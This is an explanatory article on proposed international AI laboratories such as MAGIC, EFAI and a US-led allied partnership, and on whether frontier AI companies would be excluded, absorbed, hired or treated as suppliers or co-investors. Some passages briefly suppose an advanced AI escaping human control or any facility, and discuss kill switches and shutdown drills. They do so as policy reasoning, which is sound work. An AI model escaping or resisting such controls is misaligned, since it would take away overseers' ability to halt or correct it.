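# The role of private AI companies in proposed international AI laboratories

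## What an international AI laboratory is and where companies could stand

An international AI laboratory is a body that several governments set up and oversee to develop or study advanced artificial intelligence. It is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Academics, policymakers and former company staff have proposed versions of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other private companies already train the most capable models, own them and sell access to them, so a proposal has to specify what happens to these companies. Some proposals would exclude them, while others would merge them into the laboratory, hire them, buy access to their models or share ownership with them.

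### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is a private firm that trains such models. Many proposals also cover future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though they do not all use the same threshold.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Skilled people combine the three. Compute is the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. During training, the developer runs very large amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

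As property, model weights are harder to control than chips. Anyone with access to a file of weights can copy it at almost no cost, and the owner cannot recall the copies. Chips are physical objects that few firms make, and their owner can deny other people access to them. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues infer that governments can steer AI development through compute more easily than through data, algorithms or trained models. They list a joint AI "megaproject" among the policies that compute makes possible. The co-authors differ widely on which of these policies they would want, and they count the concentration of power among the risks.

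Governments can supply an international laboratory with chips fairly directly, by buying them or by reserving time on public machines. But companies hold the weights of today's frontier models and much of the knowledge of how to train the next ones.

### Why people propose one

The most obvious reason to build an international AI laboratory is cost. Middle powers, countries with some global influence but far less than the United States or China, cannot match either of them in AI. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) starts from that premise and argues that these countries could still keep some technological independence by acting together.

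Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for an international project on grounds that would apply even to a country rich enough to go alone. (Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was at OpenAI when the paper he co-wrote with Sastry came out.) Superhuman AI would expose everyone to its risks, he says, so in fairness everyone has a claim on its benefits, and neither a firm working for profit nor a single government working for itself should build the most dangerous systems. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe or protect them from theft, and that the people best at both are scattered across projects, so the best security engineer in the world helps only one, perhaps not even the leading one. A project far ahead of all others could also stop and take its time over safety, which closely matched competitors could hardly do without losing ground.

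The laboratory gains that breathing room only if it has a large lead, and at present the companies are ahead. For it to lead, they would have to join it or fall behind, or governments would have to hold them back. Brundage prefers that they join. In his version, a small coalition of companies and countries grows over time. It first builds secure chips and data centres, then works out a safety plan, and only then pushes capabilities well past the human level. He admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", because nobody has yet written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of the companies and states it needs.

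A more modest kind of laboratory would study frontier models without training any. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes one that would produce benchmarks for testing how robust a model is, auditing tools, and datasets for measuring harmful bias, all of which profit-seeking firms may undersupply. Such a laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would need privileged access to companies' models and training data. Unless the law required companies to grant that access, the laboratory would have only the information they chose to disclose.

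So a laboratory's relation to the companies depends largely on its purpose. Unless it absorbs the companies, a laboratory that builds frontier models competes with them for chips and staff. A laboratory that only studies frontier models needs the companies.

Neither kind of laboratory is certain to be worth creating. Chatham House notes that large scientific collaborations tend to run late and over budget, and that most leading AI companies are based in the United States and China, which have little interest in a shared institution. It allows that a CERN for AI might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

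### What the comparison with CERN leaves open

CERN is a physics laboratory that European governments founded by treaty in 1954 and pay for. It builds machines that no member could afford alone, most famously the Large Hadron Collider. A council of its member states runs it, and each state has one vote.

The nickname therefore suggests who should pay for an AI laboratory and who should vote in it, but it gives no guidance on the companies. The founders of such a laboratory would have to decide from the start whether to buy the companies already developing AI, hire them or forbid them to continue. CERN's founders never faced that decision, because no firm was colliding particles for profit in 1954.

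CERN, which gave the proposals their nickname, has itself chosen a private partner to build a large AI model. In October 2026, it signed a statement of intent with the French firm Mistral to build a model for collider physics, CNA reported in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The partners will train the model on billions of simulated particle collisions, and Mistral gains access to one of the largest scientific datasets in the world. They gave no budget or timetable, so it is too early to say how they will divide the work or the rights.

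### Five questions and five roles

Brundage lists many points that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves undecided, including whether the project starts from scratch or builds on existing industry, what would induce companies to take part, and who may sell the results. Proposals differ on the role of companies mainly in how they answer five questions.

1. **Who owns the weights?** The owner decides who may run the model, copy it, sell it or publish it. A government that has paid for a model without obtaining the weights has bought a service, and the seller may be able to withdraw it.
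2. **Who employs the researchers?** An employer sets pay, secrecy rules and daily priorities. Chatham House warns that a public body without access to the best models may struggle to recruit, and also that safety researchers who move to it lose sight of what goes on inside the companies.
3. **Who pays?** Payment can take the form of money, chips, electricity or staff time. It need not mean sharing models: in one of Brundage's early steps, companies use a common site with power and guards from the government while each keeps its own chips.
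4. **Who votes?** Paying and voting can come apart. A company might hold non-voting equity, a share of ownership that earns profit but gives no say in decisions.
5. **May companies still train frontier models outside?** Under an exclusive mandate only the laboratory may train models above a stated level. Without such a rule, the laboratory is one developer among several.

The answers tend to cluster into five roles, which the table gives in their pure form.

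| Role of the companies | Who owns the weights | Who employs the researchers | Who pays | Who votes | May companies train frontier models outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | The laboratory | The laboratory | Governments | Governments | No under an exclusive mandate; otherwise yes |
| Absorbed | The laboratory, including weights that companies hand over | The laboratory, including former company staff | Governments, with assets that companies bring in | Governments, perhaps with seats for the former owners | No, or hardly: the means to do so have moved inside |
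| Contractor | The laboratory, by contract | The company | Governments, through fees to the company | Governments | Depends on the contract and on any exclusive mandate |
| Supplier | The company | Each side employs its own | The laboratory buys access, or the company donates it | Governments | Yes |
| Co-investor | The joint body, on terms the partners negotiate | Usually the joint body | Governments and companies | Both, or governments alone where companies hold non-voting equity | Usually yes |

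Exclusion can mean that the laboratory operates without the companies while they continue their own work, or that it holds an exclusive mandate that closes their frontier business, as in the MAGIC proposal. Like an exclusive mandate, absorption can leave one laboratory with no outside rivals, but it moves the companies' people, chips and models into the laboratory instead of leaving them idle.

Contractors and suppliers both sell something to the laboratory. A contractor builds a model to order and hands over the weights, roughly as in the proposal known as Intelsat for AGI, named after the intergovernmental satellite organisation. A supplier keeps the weights and lets the laboratory use the model. The European Commission already runs a small scheme similar to the supplier arrangement, but without a laboratory. The scheme, called RAISE, gives scientists access to AI resources. The Brussels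 Times, in *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), reported in October that Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia were among the first to make pledges. Donors can pledge access to advanced models, computing capacity, software licences or training, and must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interest.

### A mixed case: the European Future AI Initiative

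Real plans usually span more than one row of the table. The best recent example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is also the closest thing to a founding since October 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power than universities can provide.

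When it was launched, the EFAI laboratory did not yet exist in law. Libnanews, in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, reported that the organisers still had to create a consortium of states to pool public computing capacity and a non-profit European company to run the laboratory. Super Express, in *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, also described both as in preparation. The organisers plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027.

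For EFAI, the answers to the five questions come from several rows. Its founding private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, are contributing like co-investors. They have committed €800 million over five years, the larger part of an announced total of just over €1 billion. Part of that will arrive as computing time and engineering help, which is what a supplier provides, and Libnanews notes that the launch documents do not give the share that will reach the laboratory in cash. The seven states intend to add 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, which is a respectable number in a single cluster but much less useful for large training runs if the chips are spread over many sites.

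Voting power and staffing are more public than the funding. The states' consortium is to be the laboratory's shareholder, and the laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Researchers and entrepreneurs sit in a personal capacity on an advisory committee that will help choose the management and write the rules for allocating public resources. If the consortium remains the only shareholder, the firms will have provided most of the announced money without owning any of the laboratory.

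The founders have not decided what to do with the model weights. According to Libnanews, the launch statement sets no licence terms for models or their parameters. Those terms will determine how an outside university or a competing firm can use the laboratory's work. The founders promise open science and also hope for start-ups based on the results, but these aims are in tension because a start-up has less to sell if anyone can download the same model.

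The fifth question barely applies to EFAI, which does not aim to displace anyone. The Élysée wants Europe to keep supporting its existing companies alongside the laboratory. The founders' programme focuses on models of the physical world, simulation and new learning methods rather than the chatbots that frontier companies sell, although Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presented EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models. The budget also suggests that EFAI is not meant to compete with those companies, because it is small next to the tens of billions of dollars that Brundage says the largest private data centres cost. Neither AMD nor Schwarz Digits is a frontier company.

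Frontier companies did reach a looser agreement with governments that November, when Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the firms promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The firms kept their models, staff and votes, and the signatories did not create a joint laboratory. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

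## Shutting companies out of the laboratory or of frontier development

Excluding the companies can mean banning them from frontier development, which gives the laboratory an exclusive mandate and ends their frontier business. It can also mean keeping the laboratory independent of them, so that it takes none of their money and gives them no votes. This affects the companies very little, because they may still train whatever models they like.

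### MAGIC: one lawful developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the best-known scheme for a ban, which would give a single institution a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They argue that a model can become dangerous during training, so auditing finished models is too late. They conclude that someone must monitor the training itself and be able to abort it, which in their view requires one central facility and a moratorium on advanced development everywhere else.

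MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collective. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. Its researchers would begin at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and look for designs that people can interpret and keep within bounds. They would move on to stronger models only after proving the weaker ones safe. MAGIC's computers would be cut off from the internet, and its staff would face strict background checks and the threat of prison for leaks. A treaty would open membership to all countries and share the benefits among them, although only a small, vetted group would work on the most advanced research.

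To enforce the moratorium, signatory states would order cloud providers, on which nearly all AI companies rely, to block any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. Later, states would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict their export to countries outside the treaty. The cap would fall over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute.

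A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common choice for AI training in 2023, would need roughly a month to perform 10^24 operations, which is now a small job. If EFAI's chips match the H100, the processor time its member states intend to provide would be enough to do this more than a hundred times a year. A MAGIC treaty would therefore restrict other public laboratories as much as it restricts the companies.

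Companies could continue their work below the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples of narrow AI, built for one kind of task, that the moratorium would not affect. But the cap applies to the number of operations regardless of their purpose, so a very large model for a single scientific task would also exceed it. MAGIC would also start by building narrow systems, including some for medical research, and share the results with all members at little or no cost. Companies would then face a publicly funded competitor in some of the fields still open to them.

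MAGIC would recruit researchers individually. It would attract them with funding, reputation and its monopoly on the most advanced work, and screen them for expertise, security risks and conflicts of interest. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. However, the proposal does not include buying the companies' chips or data centres, transferring their model weights or compensating their investors, even though MAGIC's first experiments would use "the largest current models", which the companies own.

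Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility and the legislation that a ban would need. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could first pass national moratoria, which would then lead to a treaty. They do not discuss whether frontier companies would fight laws that shut down their main business.

### How the scheme changed

Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company, when he co-wrote the MAGIC proposal. He then founded ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He has changed the proposal in his later work.

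*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) kept MAGIC as the only developer above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 operations, and gave more detail on what companies could do below it. Between that threshold and a lower "danger threshold", a company could train a model only if it convinced a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, it would need no permission from MAGIC. MAGIC would set the moratorium threshold and maintain a "kill switch", a set of alarms and procedures that governments could use to quickly halt a training run or take a model offline. Governments would hold regular drills, and one suggestion is to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

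Companies may be able to do less between the thresholds than it appears. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in the sense he requires, so a strict regulator might approve nothing in that range.

The treaty that accompanied these proposals drops the exemption for a laboratory. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require states, under Article II, to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above the cap, for civilian or military purposes. Under Article VI, states would negotiate to create an agency that enforces the treaty and studies how to control very powerful systems. The agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence, but neither article lets it train systems above the cap before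 then.

This draft is also harsher on companies than MAGIC's moratorium on new training runs, because its ban on possession and use extends to existing models. Since 2023, companies have trained models with well over 10^24 operations, so the same clause would now take their leading products off the market.

ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with a prohibition phase that aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions then make that restraint stable, and scientists lay the foundations for transformative AI under human control only after that. One reader suggested that the industry might accept the plan more easily if GUARD, the plan's laboratory, could sell shares and subscriptions as companies do. By June 2026 Miotti was emphasizing the prohibition itself, and called an international ban "the only solution" in *We Need an International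 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion (Miotti 2026).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty would place auditors permanently inside selected high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research. This suggests that former AI companies could survive in other work, some with auditors on site.

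### The atomic precedent

In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti wrote that MAGIC, like CERN, would let humanity take AGI development out of private hands. But CERN took nothing away from private firms. The closer precedent is the 1946 American plan for an international atomic authority. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* presents that plan as a missed chance to avoid decades of nuclear close calls.

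Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) retells the history with AI in mind. The plan began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write and the US State Department received in March 1946. According to Signore Galilei, the report concluded that ordinary inspection and policing could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The same uranium and many of the same plants can be used for either power or bombs, so an inspector would have had to guess at a government's intentions. The report instead proposed that an Atomic Development Authority take control of the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

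The report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. It reserved dangerous activities for the authority. Nations and private organisations could do the rest, including medical work with radioactive tracers, research in small reactors, and power generation with "denatured" fuel, which the authority would first treat to make it hard to use in a bomb. This would make breaches easy to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, for example, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever the uranium is for.

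MAGIC's cap has the same advantage. A company that trains a model with more than 10^24 operations has broken the rule, and nobody has to establish its motives. But the cap is less stable than the line drawn for atomic energy, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute that a given capability requires, whereas a bomb needs a minimum quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium. The atomic line was also less firm than it looked, because scientists soon acknowledged that denaturing alone did not make fuel safe.

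President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to adapt the plan and present it to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan would have bypassed the Soviet veto in the Security Council, stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb and imposed intrusive inspections. In return, the United States promised to disarm eventually, which Signore Galilei calls a "pinky promise". The Soviets demanded a rewrite. Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, adds that the Soviets made a similar proposal, but no version could win the approval of all five veto powers. He hopes that a different treaty-making process would keep an AI agreement from failing the same way. Talks continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, ending the chance to create a central authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, was much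 weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

The prospects for MAGIC look worse than those of the 1946 Baruch Plan in two respects. First, governments already controlled nearly all the dangerous work in 1946, so the Baruch Plan depended on agreement between states. A MAGIC treaty needs that agreement, and its members would also have to close down a private industry. Second, only the United States had the bomb in 1946, whereas leading AI companies already operate in both the United States and China. This is closer to the situation in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

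### A laboratory without company money or votes

Independence from industry requires no such treaty among rivals. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, wants a European research centre on the model of CERN. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of its board, set out six attributes to which CAIRNE attributes CERN's success:

1. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
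2. No industry, single nation or single organisation controls it directly, and it takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests.
3. Each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
4. Its funding is large, stable and long-term, because the treaty binds its members.
5. It brings talent, money and equipment together in one place.
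6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time, then return to their home institutions, research groups and companies.

Hoos and Irgens use this list to criticise the European Commission, which has described its network of AI supercomputers and a bundle of research grants as "akin to a CERN for AI". They think neither is much like a CERN for AI.

EFAI would fall short on the second attribute because most of its money comes from private partners, even though the states' consortium is to be its shareholder. CAIRNE's rule is stricter, for a practical reason. A donor without a vote can still decline to renew its gift, and the managers of a laboratory that depends on donated computing time will consider that when they choose projects.

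The six attributes put no limit on what companies do elsewhere, and the last one helps them, because scientists return to their firms with new knowledge. MAGIC's non-compete clauses are meant to prevent that kind of movement. Hoos and Irgens want to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, so knowledge reaching European companies serves their aim, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues fear that even techniques developed for safety could make dangerous models more capable if they spread.

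Public money that goes to private firms can also end up benefiting foreign owners. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) warn that a foreign company may buy a firm that taxpayers helped to build. Their example is Silo AI, a Finnish start-up supported by Finnish and EU supercomputing resources. In 2024 the American firm AMD announced that it was buying Silo AI for $665 million.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless want private firms to take part. They propose that middle powers combine their existing efforts in a "Public AI Company", as European governments combined their national aircraft industries in Airbus. Each country would contribute at least one "national entity", which could be a public laboratory such as Spain's BSC, a regional coalition, or a smaller private developer such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere. The members would share compute, a brand and the expensive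 first stage of training, and each would then adapt and run models for its own country. The consortium could begin with four laboratories. The options for its legal form include a full merger and a cooperative, and states could support it by taking equity or committing to buy its services.

They also doubt that publicly funded research consortia, in which they include the proposals for a CERN for AI, could compete with frontier companies. They think such consortia create public value and protect sovereignty, but have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. They do not expect private national champions to compete alone either. Mistral's chatbot, for example, had less than 4% of its home market in 2025.

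The sale of Silo AI is weak evidence that a laboratory should take only public money. A foreign buyer could acquire the firm because its private owners were able to sell it, and public shareholding can prevent such a sale even when a laboratory accepts private money. AMD, for example, is helping to fund EFAI but cannot buy it while the states' consortium holds all the shares. AMD could still hire EFAI's researchers or buy start-ups they create.

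### Can a ban exempt a laboratory?

Some people who favour a ban object to exempting anyone from it. The case for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build AI safely above it, and this is as true of an international laboratory as of OpenAI. A system that can escape human control can escape from either. Changing the level of the cap does not solve this. If the cap is so low that going somewhat above it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that exceeding it is dangerous, MAGIC should not exceed it either. An exemption also makes the ban harder to defend in public, because every government can claim to be the responsible party that deserves one.

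Hausenloy and colleagues partly answer this by describing how MAGIC would use its exemption. It would first build models that only match existing ones and prove them safe, then expand slowly. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Miotti adds that the cap would free MAGIC from competition, so it could stop without falling behind. The danger of a training run depends partly on how the developer conducts it, and an isolated laboratory with no product to launch can be more cautious than a company. Someone may also have to run such experiments before people know enough to lift the ban.

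This answer is reasonable for systems that isolation and careful staff can contain. It fails for a superintelligence that could escape any facility, which is the danger the ban is mainly meant to avert. It also depends on a proof of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce.

The draft treaty addresses the objection better, because its agency would need compelling evidence before anyone could exceed the cap. But the agency would have to gather that evidence from weaker models, which may not behave like stronger ones. It would also judge its own evidence, since it would both study powerful systems and decide when to lift the cap. A separate regulator could make that decision, though the draft does not provide for one.

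Another approach is to apply the same test to everybody. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a proposal that TIME published, any laboratory could develop more general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the model was below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure taken from the safety standard for nuclear reactors. A common test removes the special privilege, and companies could in principle pass it. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from tested components and long operating experience, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI.

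### Independence leaves the race in place

An independent laboratory needs no exemption, because its independence does not prohibit anyone from doing frontier development. For the same reason, it does not slow the companies down. Even if a public laboratory refuses their money, each frontier company still has reason to hurry because its rivals might get ahead.

Hausenloy and colleagues call the underlying problem a "safety tax". Safer designs take longer and may be less capable, while more compute and a direct internet connection make a model more attractive to customers. Competition therefore favours developers who take less care. MAGIC could accept the disadvantages of safer designs because the ban would remove its competitors. Without a ban, a laboratory that accepts them will tend to fall behind.

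An international laboratory could instead try to keep up with the companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries outside the United States and China could probably pool enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years. Keeping pace as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment. If governments paid for it, they would add another competitor to the race and give the companies a further reason to hurry.

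This is a problem for people who hope that a laboratory modelled on CERN will make frontier AI safer. Such a laboratory could publish safety methods that companies have little incentive to develop, but the companies would still decide whether to use them. The problem does not undermine the aims of CAIRNE's plan, since Hoos and Irgens want to strengthen European science and do not promise to restrain anyone.

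## Merging the companies into the laboratory

An independent laboratory would leave the companies racing one another. Merging them into the laboratory would end that race, and the laboratory could start from the best existing models instead of having to catch up. Governments would first have to buy companies that investors value in the trillions of dollars, or persuade the owners to pool them, and the employees would have to agree to join.

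### What would change hands

Model weights are the easiest asset to move, but the rights to use them may be harder to obtain. Microsoft, for example, has commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Their agreement long included a clause that would have ended those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, but the clause itself appeared to end on 27 April, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who traced it through OpenAI's website. Microsoft could therefore still be entitled to sell OpenAI's technology after a laboratory took over the company.

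Frontier companies rent many of the chips they use. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A laboratory that bought Anthropic would get computing power mostly as a right to use other firms' machines, and would take on very large payments for it.

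A buyer can also obtain the know-how recorded in a company's code, internal documents and records of failed experiments, but the rest is known only to its staff. Brundage sees a gain from combining the know-how of several companies. New results from one company fairly often surprise people at the others, which suggests that each has know-how its rivals lack.

A laboratory that absorbed a company would also take on its customers. At the end of September, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, and its third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The laboratory could keep this business to help pay for its computing, but it would then have to keep customers satisfied. If it closed the business, governments would have to replace the income.

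Whoever buys a whole company also takes on its lawsuits. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has argued that Anthropic and OpenAI suddenly began to talk about government intervention because they wanted to shift liabilities such as copyright claims to the government. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) recounts the interview in which he said this.

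### Three legal routes

Governments could buy the companies from willing owners. A state could instead force the sale by law and pay compensation, and the owners could contest the amount in court. Or the companies could merge voluntarily, with their owners exchanging shares for a stake in the joint body. A merger needs little cash but requires the consent of every leading company, since any company that stays outside can keep competing.

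Only a state with authority over a company can compel its sale. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so neither the laboratory nor its other members could seize them. The United States would have to nationalise them and then share control with foreign governments, and sharing control might be harder to defend at home than nationalisation.

American law may not provide a ready way to merge the companies into a laboratory. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names the Defense Production Act as the main authority Washington might rely on. The act mainly lets the government require companies to complete its orders before all others. That could give a laboratory priority for chips, but it is much weaker than a power to transfer ownership of the companies.

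Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary merger because it restricts cooperation between competitors. Brundage, who says he is not a lawyer, suspects that companies would need special permission from governments for at least some of the work, since the law has no exception for safety.

### The allied partnership

Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would begin as a joint project with the companies and absorb them only later. Its state members would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Possible corporate partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, the chip designer Nvidia, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips. He would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable.

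The plan has five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site, probably in the United States. Other customers will already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership makes an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy chips of the next generation.
2. With these chips, the partnership builds a pilot cluster and trains a frontier model, which it tests throughout and guards against theft by foreign states. People in member countries use the model remotely. Alternatively, the partnership transfers the weights to licensed companies and agencies, which adapt the model and sell access to it.
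3. If the pilot succeeds, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for newer chips, a larger cluster and a stronger model.
4. The partnership folds in the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else for a set period. When it moves on to the next generation, it passes the old chips to licensed users.
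5. The partnership makes agreements with rivals such as China, which might inspect it and receive evidence that no secret training run is under way.

The partnership would absorb the companies in the fourth phase. Belfield says this would not ban private developers from frontier training, since a company outside the partnership could still train smaller models or build on other developers' models. A company with a large stock of older chips might even keep up for a while. But if only the partnership could buy new chips, outsiders would eventually have to stop frontier training, much as they would under MAGIC's cap. The main difference is that, in return, they could join the partnership, license its models and profit from them. Belfield considers this offer the most likely way to win their active cooperation.

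Belfield considers CERN a poor model for this partnership because frontier AI has military uses and its owners will want to keep it from rivals. He compares the partnership instead with the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 aircraft. The United States leads that programme, Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor, and allies including Britain, Canada, Australia and Norway share the cost. The allies fall into three tiers, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether they can bid for subcontracts and how early they get access. Belfield puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of a data-centre cluster that he thinks could be possible by 2030. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

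The comparison fits the pilot better than the fourth phase. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 to order and remains a separate company, which is closer to the contractor role in Intelsat for AGI than to a merger. It also had no private market to give up, since only governments buy fighters. OpenAI and Anthropic do sell to private customers, and under the fourth phase they would stop developing frontier models for that market on their own.

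The US government would have the most control over the partnership, as it does over the fighter programme. Belfield considers giving every member a vote or a veto, but expects the US government to fear deadlock or being outvoted. More likely, it would decide after notifying or consulting the allies and companies, which could withdraw if they objected. The fourth phase would undermine this safeguard for the companies, because the newest chips would go only to the partnership and a company that withdrew would lose access to them.

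The plan also relies on chip makers that now own shares in the companies it would pressure. The Korea Times reported that Nvidia, TSMC, AMD and Broadcom all invested in Anthropic's private share sale in November. In February, Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If these suppliers sold their newest chips only to the partnership, they could lose money on their investments. They might still agree if the partnership paid enough, or if Anthropic and OpenAI had already decided to join.

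Belfield's case for sharing costs has weakened since 2024. He expected spending hundreds of billions of dollars on one cluster and training run to mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms. Anthropic's commitments of nearly $900 billion suggest private funding can exceed that amount, although they presumably also cover computing to serve customers. But investors may not support such spending for long, and many already doubt it will pay off.

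### How he ranks the alternatives

Belfield ranks the allied partnership, a private company's project and a single government's project on seven properties, with 1 as the best rank.

| Property | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Safeguards prevent theft of the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
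| Safe | The developer releases nothing until rigorous tests show it to be safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race tempts developers to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | There is little risk that a threatened state starts a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge are unlikely to use AI to manipulate people or seize power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

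Private projects rank last on safety because competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release models quickly. A national project could enforce the strictest security, but other states would fear it, and a government could use it against democracy at home. The allied project does well because several democratic governments would be involved in its decisions and could reassure rivals more easily, but it may never happen.

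The ranks are Belfield's own judgement, not based on measurement, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Adding them up would be misleading because they do not show how large the gaps are. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" also overlap, since both depend largely on how other states react. Feasibility deserves more weight than the other properties because the partnership can only deliver its advantages if it is created.

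The allied project's advantage over a national one also looks smaller given how he expects it to work. If the US government makes the decisions and the allies can only object or leave, a rival state may see little difference between the two projects. The allies would still make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret, which is one of his main reasons for including them.

### The price of nationalisation

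Belfield thinks the United States is very unlikely to nationalise the companies. Buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would provoke lawsuits and political resistance. The government has had little interest or experience in large nationalisations for decades. He adds that technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that much of that value depended on AI. He argues that no government would want to crash the stock market by preventing these companies from profiting from AI.

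The price can be estimated from company valuations. OpenAI, one of the two best-known independent developers, was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September. In October, it was reported to have lowered its target to $1.25 trillion (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026, *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage*). Nairametrics reported that OpenAI received the first $11 billion of the new funding in November at the lower valuation.

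Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May, according to *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (The Paypers, 2026). It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (Gulf News).

Together, the two companies were worth about $3 trillion in November, up from about $1.8 trillion at their spring valuations. Belfield was right that the price would be in the trillions. The November total is more than twenty times the €100 billion that the European Commission was reportedly considering for AI research when he wrote.

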